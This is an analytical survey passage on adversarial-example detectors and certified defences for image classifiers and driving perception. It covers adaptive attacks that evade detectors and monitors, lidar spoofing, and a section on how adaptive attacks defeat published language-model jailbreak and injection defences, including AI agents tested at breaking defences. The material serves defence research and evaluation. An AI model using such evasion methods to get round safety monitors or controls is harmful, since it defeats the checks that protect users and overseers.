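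The theorem is a plausibility test. It can't prove that robust detection is impossible, because people recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty, so at least one robust classifier exists. The impractical classifier may also be better than the practical ones. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether unlimited computing time would help, but he gives two reasons to doubt it. His classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power. Existing training methods already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and do much worse on new ones.

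The figure of 12 out of 14 is also open to some dispute. Most of the designers had measured detection only against a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. A designer who never meant to claim worst-case robustness could object that the theorem refutes a claim they didn't make. The objection would be fair if the designer's paper had clearly limited its claim to the attacks tested, but Tramèr found that designers tended to conclude from a few fixed attacks that their detectors would withstand all attacks.

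A detector can also pass the test and still fail. Roth and colleagues based theirs on the observation that adding random noise to an adversarial picture tends to push the classifier back towards the correct answer. They reported that it caught 99 per cent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its implied accuracy was 66 per cent, below the 79 per cent reached by the best classifier, so it raised no suspicion.

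Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked the detector in two ways. They first used the method its designers had suggested for an informed attacker, which looks for alterations that still work after noise is added. With the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the detector caught between 49 and 88 per cent of these attacks, depending on the amount of noise. They then looked for altered pictures whose scores, with and without noise, matched those of ordinary pictures of the target class. The detector caught at most 2.2 per cent of these. Since it rejected 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, an alarm was, if anything, evidence that a picture was genuine.

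Retraining didn't help for long. A new detector trained on the second kind of attack caught 62.7 per cent of those attacks, but only 1.7 per cent of attacks aimed at the new detector. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the detection rate was 2.9 per cent.

### A detector that reportedly holds up

Some designers report much better results. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, built a detector that records how far, and in what direction, each block of the classifier's layers shifts a picture's internal representation. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, then uses these measurements to vote on whether the picture is adversarial. The team also trained the classifier to shift ordinary pictures as little as possible, so that unusual shifts would stand out.

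The detector caught nearly all the successful attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. The team then tried two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attacker could see only whether the detector had raised an alarm, and used this to adjust pictures it had caught. This turned 6.8 per cent of them into undetected attacks. In the second, the attacker knew which measurements the detector used, looked for a set the forest would accept, and searched for a picture that produced them. This worked for 14 per cent. The team concluded that detection fell to 85 per cent at worst.

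That figure applies to the specially trained classifier. With an ordinary classifier, even the first attack got 16.5 per cent of the detected pictures through, so the detection rate was around 83 per cent. The difference is small, and either result would be remarkable if it were the true worst case.

The attacks were probably too weak to show that. A decision tree compares measurements with thresholds, so a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't affect the result unless it pushes a measurement across a threshold. This gives no guidance to an attacker who relies on calculating the effect of tiny changes. Karkar and colleagues had to attack the network and the forest separately, and they acknowledge that a method designed for random forests might do better. On the other hand, they didn't attack the best version of their detector, which combines two forests and which they expect to be harder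 to fool.

The forest is an obstacle to one kind of search, but many undetected adversarial images may still exist. Attackers often get around such an obstacle by replacing it with a smooth approximation during the search. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which describes another detector based on a network's inner layers, used this technique to test its own design.

Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for caution. With the specially trained classifier, Karkar and colleagues report 6.5 per cent classification errors, 1.5 per cent false alarms and almost no missed attacks against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when each pixel could change by up to 3 per cent. By the theorem, these figures imply a classifier with an accuracy of about 92 per cent at half that distance. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79 per cent there. These results come from attackers who ignored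 the detector. The adaptive attacks had no fixed distance limit, so the theorem can't be applied directly to the 85 per cent.

### Recent detectors of adversarial images

Designers now attack their own detectors more often. *USAD* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) describe tests in which the attacker tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. These tests are better than tests with fixed attacks, but the designers who run them have an interest in the detector passing.

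In the most detailed recent comparison, *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four standard types of detector on three image datasets. Between 97 and 100 per cent of the successful adversarial examples got past the detectors. One was a simplified version of the detector by Lee and colleagues, which Tramèr had marked as implausible in a comparison four years earlier.

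Their own detector is a second network, called a verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, the researchers repeatedly generate pictures that fool the classifier and confuse the current verifier, and teach the verifier to recognise the original class. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier's support for the classifier's answer falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to reject about 5 per cent of ordinary pictures.

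When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3.1 per cent of its range, between 51 and 57 per cent of attacks got past the verifier. This result depended on training the verifier against adaptive attacks. In a separate test without that training, 99.8 per cent got through. Hosseini and colleagues had tried a similar approach and detected 2.9 per cent of attacks, but their detector used only the classifier's output scores, whereas the verifier uses the image itself.

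The verifier's results also pass Tramèr's test easily. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy with detection is about 30 per cent, counting misses, false alarms and classification errors. The theorem therefore implies only a classifier far worse than the best existing ones, so the verifier's claim is believable.

The figures depend heavily on how the attacker may change the picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran an attack that limited the total distortion instead of the change to each pixel. About 95 per cent of these attacks got past the verifier on two of the three collections, and 38 per cent did on the third. The researchers use a limit on distortion in place of a reachable attack set, but a real attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best. On CIFAR-10, that choice lowers the verifier's coverage from about 43 per cent to about 4 per cent. Even the 43 per cent figure assumes that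 the attacker can't choose the starting picture.

### The same pattern in language models

Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from making a model produce harmful text or act against its user's wishes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Not all of these defences are detectors, so the result is better evidence about how researchers test defences than about detection in particular.

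The attackers in that study had plenty of computing power, and the team didn't try to measure how much of it each attack needed, which someone who runs a real system might reasonably want to know. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors isn't secure in the way a cryptographic code is. The designer of a 64-bit message tag can calculate how long it will take to guess. Nobody has a comparable calculation for these defences, and a better search method may suddenly reduce the computing an attack needs.

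Simple programs that need little computation break image defences more reliably than people do, but skilled people still did better than automated methods at attacking language models. The participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants succeeded in every scenario they tried.

Tests with fixed attacks can lead an engineer to choose the defence that is weaker against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist hidden instructions. On one model, the method that did better against fixed attacks let through 57.4 per cent of adaptive ones, while the other let through 37 per cent.

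### Automating the attacks

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time and brings little credit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective, but that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single one worth a paper. They tend to publish when they can break eight or ten at once. Many detectors have therefore never been independently tested, and the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that a detector works.

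Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial images. They gave the agents a description of each defence and its code, and asked for images that would defeat it. The test set included 51 implementations from published research and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the exercises but only 13 per cent of the research implementations. The best agent on the research implementations broke 21 per cent.

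These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. They are also weak evidence of how strong the defences are. The exercises use ideas from the same research literature, rewritten in clean and simple code, so untidy code probably explains much of the agents' failure. An attacker who can handle untidy code, with or without an AI agent, faces a detector that may be no harder to defeat than the exercises.

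## Detectors with a proven worst-case bound

Attack experiments give only an upper bound on a detector's worst-case coverage. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit evades the detector on a given picture, so it gives a lower bound. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, argue that detectors need such proofs because adaptive attacks have broken most earlier designs.

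The limit is usually the largest change the attacker may make to each pixel. Nobody can test every picture within it, so the proof calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network could give for those pictures. A picture gets a certificate only if no output in the range is both wrong and accepted. The range may be wider than necessary, which cannot cause a false certificate but can leave a picture uncertified even if no real attack could produce the bad output.

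### Interval bound propagation on a tiny network

The simplest way to calculate the range is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it to train networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

Suppose a network receives two pixels with brightness x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4, and answers "stop", "go" or "alarm". The right answer is "stop", so "go" would be dangerous. The network first calculates two hidden values and replaces any negative result with zero:

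h₁ = 3x₁ − 3x₂

h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 3

It then gives "stop" the score 2h₂, "go" the score 2h₁ and "alarm" the score 4h₁ − h₂ − 4, and picks the one with the highest score. For the original pixels, "stop" scores 14, "alarm" 13 and "go" 12.

The attacker may change each pixel by up to 1. The lowest possible h₁ combines the lowest x₁, which has a positive weight, with the highest x₂, which has a negative weight, so it is 3 × 5 − 3 × 5 = 0. The same method gives the other rows.

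| Quantity | Original | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| x₂ | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| h₁ | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| h₂ | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Lead of "stop" over "go": 2h₂ − 2h₁ | 2 | −14 | 18 |
| Lead of "alarm" over "go": 2h₁ − h₂ − 4 | 1 | −13 | 15 |
| Sum of the two leads: h₂ − 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

An undetected attack needs "go" to beat both other answers, so both of their leads over "go" would have to be negative. Neither lead's range rules this out on its own, but the leads always sum to at least 1, so they can't both be negative. At least one of the other answers therefore beats "go" at every point within the limit, and the picture is certified. Pixel values of 7 and 3 give "go" 24 points, "stop" 14 and the alarm 37, so the picture wouldn't be certified without the alarm.

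The ranges are partly too pessimistic. A lead of −14 would need h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 5 at the same time, but the first requires x₁ = 7 and the second x₁ = 5. The true minimum is −10. When the attacker's limit exceeds 1.5, the ranges allow the sum of the leads to be negative, so the proof cannot certify the detector, even though no attack succeeds until the limit exceeds about 1.83. At a limit of 2, the pixels 4 and 2.73 produce an undetected "go".

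The excess width grows with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) compared a two-layer network with an equivalent three-layer one on 400 points. The method failed to verify 13 points for the two-layer network and 21 for the three-layer one. Designers therefore tend to keep certified networks small and to reward narrow ranges during training. Other methods get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with every unit whose sign is uncertain.

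### Certified detectors of adversarial images

Sheikholeslami and colleagues gave a classifier an extra answer, "abstain", which works like the alarm above. Baharlouei and colleagues added several such answers, so that different kinds of altered picture could trigger different answers. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, all calculated with interval bounds. "Certified" means that no alteration within the limit makes the network accept a wrong label.

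| Network | Limit per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified share of test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain answer | 3.1 per cent | 49.5 per cent | 31.6 per cent |
| One (Sheikholeslami and colleagues) | 3.1 per cent | 44.4 per cent | 36.4 per cent |
| Several (Baharlouei and colleagues) | 3.1 per cent | 43.3 per cent | 38.6 per cent |
| No abstain answer | 6.3 per cent | 31.0 per cent | 21.9 per cent |
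| One (Sheikholeslami and colleagues) | 6.3 per cent | 33.6 per cent | 32.1 per cent |
| Several (Baharlouei and colleagues) | 6.3 per cent | 33.8 per cent | 35.4 per cent |

The share certified at 3.1 per cent is higher than the 30 per cent or so that the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far achieved under attack, and it can't fall when someone invents a better attack. But an ordinary network labels about 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, so obtaining the proof halves the accuracy. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved for a simpler two-class problem that a trade-off of this kind exists however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

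The network in the last row has more certified pictures than correct answers because the certificate always counts abstaining as safe, even on an unaltered picture, while ordinary accuracy counts it as an error. Under the stricter measure in Tramèr's theorem, which counts rejecting an unaltered picture as a failure, the certified share could not exceed 33.8 per cent. The stricter figure would be more useful for a plant that has to shut down at every rejection.

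Baharlouei and colleagues also report a certified share of 42.5 per cent at the smaller limit, using a tighter method of proof. In another test at the same limit, an ordinary attack succeeded on 60.3 per cent of pictures against a network with nearly the same accuracy, which would leave at most 39.7 per cent safe. An attack cannot succeed on a picture that a valid proof certifies as safe, so the two tests must have used different networks or counted success differently.

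The loss of accuracy extends beyond these designs. Tramèr found that the best certified classifier he knew of reached 39 per cent accuracy at half the smaller limit, close to what his theorem implies for a certified detector at the full limit.

### Unfamiliar pictures before and after an attack

Out-of-distribution detectors face a different attack, in which the attacker starts with a picture outside the classifier's categories, such as a flower shown to an animal classifier, and alters it until the system accepts it as an animal. Many of these detectors reject a picture when the classifier's confidence in its best answer is low, so the attacker tries to raise that confidence.

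Researchers usually score such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50. For an attacked AUC, researchers first alter each unfamiliar picture to raise the confidence it gets. For a guaranteed AUC, they use a proven upper limit on the confidence each unfamiliar picture could get after any alteration.

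*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) compared its certified detector, ProoD, with outlier exposure, a popular method that trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures. The classifier recognised nine types of animal, and the attacker could change each pixel by 1 per cent of its range.

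| Unfamiliar pictures | Outlier exposure, no attack | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 57.5 |
| Aircraft | 99.7 | 0.4 | 99.8 | 67.4 |
| Cars | 99.9 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 65.7 |
| Smooth noise | 98.0 | 1.9 | 98.6 | 52.7 |

Before the attack, outlier exposure separates cars from animals almost perfectly. Afterwards, the classifier nearly always scores the altered cars as more animal-like than real animals. An engineer who saw only the first column could not have predicted this.

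ProoD combines an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that estimates the probability p that a picture is familiar. If p is low, the system spreads its confidence evenly over the categories. With K categories, its confidence in any answer is at most

1/K + p × (K − 1)/K

Suppose there are ten categories and interval bounds prove that p stays below 0.3 for every alteration of a picture. The confidence then stays below 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37, even if the attacker controls the classifier's output completely. Only the small network needs a proof, so the classifier can be any size. It labelled 97.3 per cent of the animals correctly, compared with 97.1 per cent for outlier exposure.

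An earlier design, from Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), put the bounds on the classifier itself. On photographs of house numbers, it guaranteed an AUC of at least 97 per cent against each of four collections of unfamiliar pictures when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 per cent. Its accuracy was 96.3 per cent, slightly above that of a normally trained network. CIFAR-10 was harder because the unrelated pictures used in training included some from the CIFAR-10 categories. The version with the strongest guarantee on CIFAR-10 guaranteed an AUC of only 54 per cent against similar photographs, with changes limited to 1 per cent per pixel. Without an attack, its AUC was 70 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a normal network.

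These guarantees reduce accuracy only slightly because they cover only unfamiliar pictures. They don't cover an attacker who alters a picture of a real animal. Meinke and colleagues suggest adding a robust classifier if that matters, but this brings back the loss of accuracy.

An AUC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, whereas a working system has one, so an AUC is also not a coverage figure. Meinke and colleagues found that, at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar pictures, no method, including their own, gave a useful proven limit on the share of altered unfamiliar pictures accepted. The proven worst-case coverage at that setting was therefore close to zero. The true coverage can't have been much better, because their attacks came within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed AUC for ProoD.

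### Certified detection of patches

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, in which the attacker can change the pixels as much as they like. Interval bounds are of little use here because the range for every pixel in the patch runs from black to white. A simpler proof relies on covering up parts of the picture.

Suppose the picture is 224 pixels square and the patch is at most 32 pixels square, about 2 per cent of the area. The detector makes 36 copies of the picture and covers a different 64-pixel square in each. The squares form a six-by-six grid and overlap enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The detector classifies the original and the copies, and accepts the picture only if all the answers are the same.

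Suppose all 36 copies of a clean photograph get the right label. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one cover hides it entirely, so that copy is identical to the clean photograph's copy with the same cover and also gets the right label. The detector accepts the patched picture only if all the labels agree, so any label it accepts is right. The proof holds whatever is printed on the patch and for a network of any size.

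These detectors raise a false alarm whenever a cover hides something the classifier needs. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that certified detectors often use their fall-back for this reason, and distinguishes them from certified recovery, which guarantees the right label instead of a warning. A system that always gives the right label never accepts a wrong one, so the certified share for recovery is also a valid, if conservative, figure for detection.

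PatchCleanser, a recovery method, applies a second round of covers when the first-round answers disagree. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it correctly labels 83.9 per cent of photographs on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and certifies 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels anywhere in the picture. Its ordinary accuracy is comparable to that of the best unprotected classifiers. This is a far better trade-off between accuracy and certified coverage than the certified detectors achieve on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet is much harder. However, the attacker is weaker in one respect, because it cannot change most of the picture.

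Later work tries to improve on this. *CertMask* (2025) looks for the best arrangement of covers, and *MRCert* (2026) deals with certification after deployment, when the incoming picture may already contain a patch. A test-set certificate starts from a clean photograph with a known label, and a camera in use supplies neither.

### When the attacker chooses the picture

PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent is a worst-case figure over every patch position and design, but it is an average over the test photographs, so a different mix would give a different figure. Suppose 80 per cent of daytime photographs and 20 per cent of night-time photographs have certificates, and 70 per cent of the test photographs were taken in daytime. The overall certified share is 62 per cent, but an attacker who waits for dark faces a certified share of 20 per cent.

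An attacker who can choose the exact scene does better still, reducing guaranteed coverage to zero. The other 37.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs consist of 16.1 per cent that the system mislabels even without a patch and 21.8 per cent that it labels correctly but without proof. An attack may or may not exist for a photograph in the second group, but an attacker with a copy of the system can run the certification to find out which scenes are worth trying.

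Meinke and colleagues considered taking the worst case over all unfamiliar pictures as well as all alterations, but dismissed the result as uninteresting because a single picture with high confidence would bring it close to zero. Dismissing it is reasonable when comparing detectors, but this worst case is the relevant figure for a safety engineer whose attacker can choose the picture. Shumailov et al. (2020) state a similar restriction in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, where their guarantee assumes that the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who selects the pictures breaks that assumption even without altering them.

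Certifying each picture as it arrives gives a stronger guarantee. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a system that accepts a picture only if it can prove that every picture within the limit gets the same label. If the attacker started from an original within the limit, that original gets the same label too, so the alteration hasn't changed the answer. This holds for any original, including one the attacker chose.

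By choosing the picture, the attacker then mostly reduces the system's availability, because the system rejects whatever it can't certify, including many harmless pictures. With the CIFAR-10 network that had no abstain answer, such a system at the 3.1 per cent limit would give a correct, certified answer for only about 32 per cent of ordinary pictures. The system can also certify a wrong answer if the network gives the same wrong label to a scene and all its slight variations, and an attacker can look for such scenes.

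### Matching the limit to a physical capability

Attackers have no reason to keep each pixel within 3.1 per cent of its original value, so the usual limit is a poor description of what people can do to a camera. A printed sticker changes a few pixels completely, a shadow changes many pixels a lot, and someone who has broken into the cable between camera and computer can replace the whole picture. The limit comes from the idea that a change too small to see shouldn't alter the answer, which makes it a good test of whether a network is stable.

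Designers can choose the limit to match a stated attacker capability, as the patch limit shows. If a road sign 75 centimetres wide exactly fills a picture 224 pixels across, a 32-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker about 11 centimetres wide, and the certificate covers any design on an upright square sticker of that size. The sticker size covered depends on the camera's distance from the sign. A 15-centimetre sticker is within the limit as long as the sign takes up less than about 71 per cent of the picture's width, but exceeds it when the camera comes closer. The proof does not cover a second sticker elsewhere on the sign at any distance.

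An attacker can still use a larger sticker than the certificate covers. The designer can argue that someone would notice and remove it, but that argument depends on road inspections, and the certificate does not support it. If inspectors come once a month, an oversized sticker may stay up for weeks.

The reply is stronger when something physical enforces the limit. Suppose a camera in a factory looks through a fixed frame, and an intruder can reach only the lower tenth of the view. Interval bound propagation accepts a separate range for each pixel, so the designer can allow full black to white in that tenth and only sensor noise elsewhere. The limit then describes what the intruder can reach, provided the frame stays in place. Ranges that wide may make the bounds too loose to certify anything, in which case the designer could use covers instead, though these would hide a tenth of the view.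 If the classifier works without that tenth, the simplest solution is to crop it from every picture so that the intruder's changes never reach the network.

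## Input monitors in driving perception under physical attack

A car's camera films public roads, where anyone can put up a sticker, wear a printed shirt or leave an object in the way. Engineers can't yet prove much about the large neural networks that interpret the camera's images, so they often add an input monitor, a detector that checks whether the network can handle a given image.

### A safety case that relies on a monitor

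SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They limited the conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

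1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network searches the latest camera picture for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data.
4. If it does, and a rule check finds nothing absurd, such as a flying pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It learns from the training pictures, so it usually rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a picture if the average squared error between the picture and its rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

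SMIRK's safety analysis lists two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. In the safety case, the detector counts only as protection against ghost braking. It runs only after the network has classified something as a pedestrian, so it can't correct a miss, but it can cause new ones by rejecting real people.

The training data contained three human figures and a cylinder. For the final test, independent engineers used three new figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) and two new shapes, a cube and a pyramid.

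| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per picture, within 80 metres | 0.1 per cent | 0.21 per cent (330) | 0.015 per cent (23) |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | 7 per cent | 0.18 per cent (165) | 3.2 per cent (2,927) |

The detector rejected every cube and pyramid, and SMIRK would have exceeded its false-positive limit without the detector. The car did not brake in any of the 13 simulated drives towards such shapes. It braked in all 25 drives towards pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23 of them.

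The detector removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false positive removed. These figures count single pictures, not accidents, and the total stayed well within the team's limits. But 2,546 of the added misses were pictures of the road worker. The detector is meant to reject unusual objects, and it probably rejected these pictures because the worker's clothes were unlike the autoencoder's training data.

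### Attacks outside the safety case

Borg and colleagues say they don't consider security. They follow ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse, but excludes hostile attacks. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The test results are therefore weak evidence of how the autoencoder would handle a deliberate attack. The team chose the five shapes because the simulator offered them, and admits that simulated data limit the variety of such examples. An attacker who wanted to cause ghost braking would choose an object that resembles the training data, such as a life-size cardboard photograph of a pedestrian. An autoencoder that reconstructs pedestrians well would probably accept it.

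The radar may restrict this attacker more than the detector does. SMIRK processes the camera image only after the radar reports an object in the car's path, so a photograph on a roadside billboard can't trigger the brakes. The attacker has to put something in the road or spoof the radar as well.

An attacker who wants the car to hit a pedestrian has an easier task. If a pattern on the pedestrian's clothes makes the network miss them, the detector never runs, so its worst-case coverage of that attack is zero by design. The attacker can also exploit the detector, because SMIRK permanently treats an object as anomalous once the detector has rejected it. A pattern that leaves the pedestrian recognisable but makes the autoencoder reject the first picture would therefore stop SMIRK from braking.

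### Sorting the threats

Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should test a monitor against every threat that their safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch one kind of error and miss another. Their survey distinguishes ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, objects of an unknown type, changes in picture quality, familiar objects in unfamiliar forms (such as an overturned truck) and adversarial inputs (such as black lines painted on a road so that a car takes them for a lane). They warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and they call for monitors designed to detect them. SMIRK's shapes test a monitor against only one of the five threats, objects of an unknown type.

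Dario and colleagues connect these threats to the fault categories of dependability engineering. A picture taken outside the system's intended operating conditions usually reflects an interaction fault, a problem in the system's surroundings or use. An unfamiliar picture within those conditions may expose a development fault, such as a gap in the training data. The remaining threats are familiar-looking pictures that the model still gets wrong. Dario and colleagues include adversarial attacks here and call them subtle interaction faults.

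They assigned a type of monitor to each group and tested all three types on 2,212 simulated runway pictures. The model made an error on 20.2 per cent of the pictures.

| Monitor | What it checks | Share of the model's errors caught | Share of all pictures rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aircraft position and attitude | 23 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Out-of-distribution | Brightness and other picture properties | 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
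| Out-of-model-scope | The model's internal values | 20 per cent | 7 per cent |
| All three | – | 48 per cent | 31 per cent |

Under this scheme, SMIRK's autoencoder is an out-of-distribution monitor because it examines only the picture. The scheme assigns adversarial attacks to the out-of-model-scope monitor, which caught one in five errors in these experiments with no attacker present. Dario and colleagues also corrupted the pictures with blur, fog and noise. Under the heaviest noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6 per cent of the model's errors, while the out-of-distribution monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every picture. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, so they do not show whether the out-of-model-scope monitor can catch them.

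Even a test of every threat may produce only averages. Dario and colleagues use measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, the safety gain is the share of pictures on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm, and the residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts. The share of errors caught is then

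safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard) = 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.105) = 48 per cent

for the three monitors together. The general definitions weight each input by its likelihood in random sampling from the operating conditions, so this is average coverage. Guerin and colleagues warn that the result holds only for the model and conditions tested.

### Comparing camera and lidar

A monitor can also compare one sensor's output with another's. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a method by Liu and Park that projects lidar points onto the camera image and checks whether the objects found by the two sensors match.

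A single camera measures direction much better than distance, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the attacker sends laser pulses into the lidar to imitate reflections from an object 20 metres ahead in the same direction. The false points fall inside the box drawn around the real car in the camera image. If the monitor compares only positions in the image, the sensors appear to agree, and the system may brake for an object that isn't there.

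A stricter monitor could also compare sizes. A car at 20 metres should look twice as wide as one at 40 metres, so the camera's box would be too narrow. The attacker would then have to imitate something half as wide as a car, such as a motorcycle, and the monitor could check whether the camera had also found a motorcycle. Each added comparison removes some attacks from the blind region, but the attacker can still use any that remain.

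### Checking how objects move

Other monitors check whether objects move plausibly over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a prototype that uses motion prediction to find fake cars in lidar data. The prototype had a detection success rate of 98 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent, and ran 41 times a second. An attacker who knows about such a monitor would try to make the fake car follow a path that a real car could take.

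PercepGuard, designed by Man and colleagues, uses an object's motion to check its type. According to *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a neural network predicts the type from how the object's bounding box, the rectangle drawn around it in the picture, changes over time. If the box moves and grows like a car's but the camera system classifies the object as a pedestrian, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

*Fight Fire with Fire* tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians. PercepGuard achieved an F1 score of 0.781 out of 1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that are caught. PercepGuard was built for this kind of attack, which changes an object's apparent type but not its motion.

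Attacks that alter the box instead are much harder for PercepGuard to detect. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one that shifts the boxes slightly, so that the car wrongly predicts where another vehicle will go. That vehicle still looks and moves like a vehicle. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 attack scenes.

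*FlyTrap* (2025) tested PercepGuard in a different setting, against an attack that draws a camera-guided tracking system too close to its target. PercepGuard caught the basic attack at a high rate but caught a variant called FlyTrap-ATG only 2.8 per cent of the time on average, too rarely to offer much protection. The paper notes that this detection rate is below PercepGuard's published false alarm rate of 5 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 5 per cent comes from busy driving scenes, and the false alarm rate was lower in the simpler scenes used here. An alarm may therefore still have been weak evidence of an attack.

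Both tests used recorded data, so they don't show how a complete car would have reacted. Like adaptive tests of adversarial-image detectors, they do show that a high detection rate against one attack is weak evidence of a high rate against another.

*FlyTrap* also tested VOGUES, a monitor that compares a tracker's output with that of a separate object detector. VOGUES raised more alarms under attack than during normal tracking, because the attack didn't fool the object detector consistently across pictures and videos. The paper attributes this inconsistency to a known limitation of current attacks on object detectors, so a better attack could eliminate the difference in alarms.

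### How many false outputs cross-checks can identify

Antonante and colleagues give a method for calculating, without assuming how often each fault occurs, how many faults a set of cross-checks can identify. They call a system κ-diagnosable if the results of its checks always identify every fault when there are at most κ faults. This requires that different sets of up to κ faults never produce the same results.

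Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report the distance to the nearest obstacle, and three checks each compare a different pair of reports. Two correct reports always agree, and a false report always disagrees with a correct one. Two false reports may agree or disagree.

| False reports | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
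| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, disagreeing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, agreeing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three, agreeing | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first four rows all differ, so the system can identify any single false report, which makes it 1-diagnosable. It isn't 2-diagnosable, because a camera and a lidar that agree on a false distance produce the same results as a faulty radar.

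For checks of this kind, Antonante and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. This is sensible for accidental faults, since one is usually more likely than two. Here, however, it would identify the radar as faulty, when the radar is the only sensor giving correct data. If the car then ignored the radar, it would drive on false data from the other two sensors, much as the residual test on three thermometers discarded the only correct reading. With five sensors compared in pairs, three correct sensors would outnumber two false ones, so the system could identify both false sensors.

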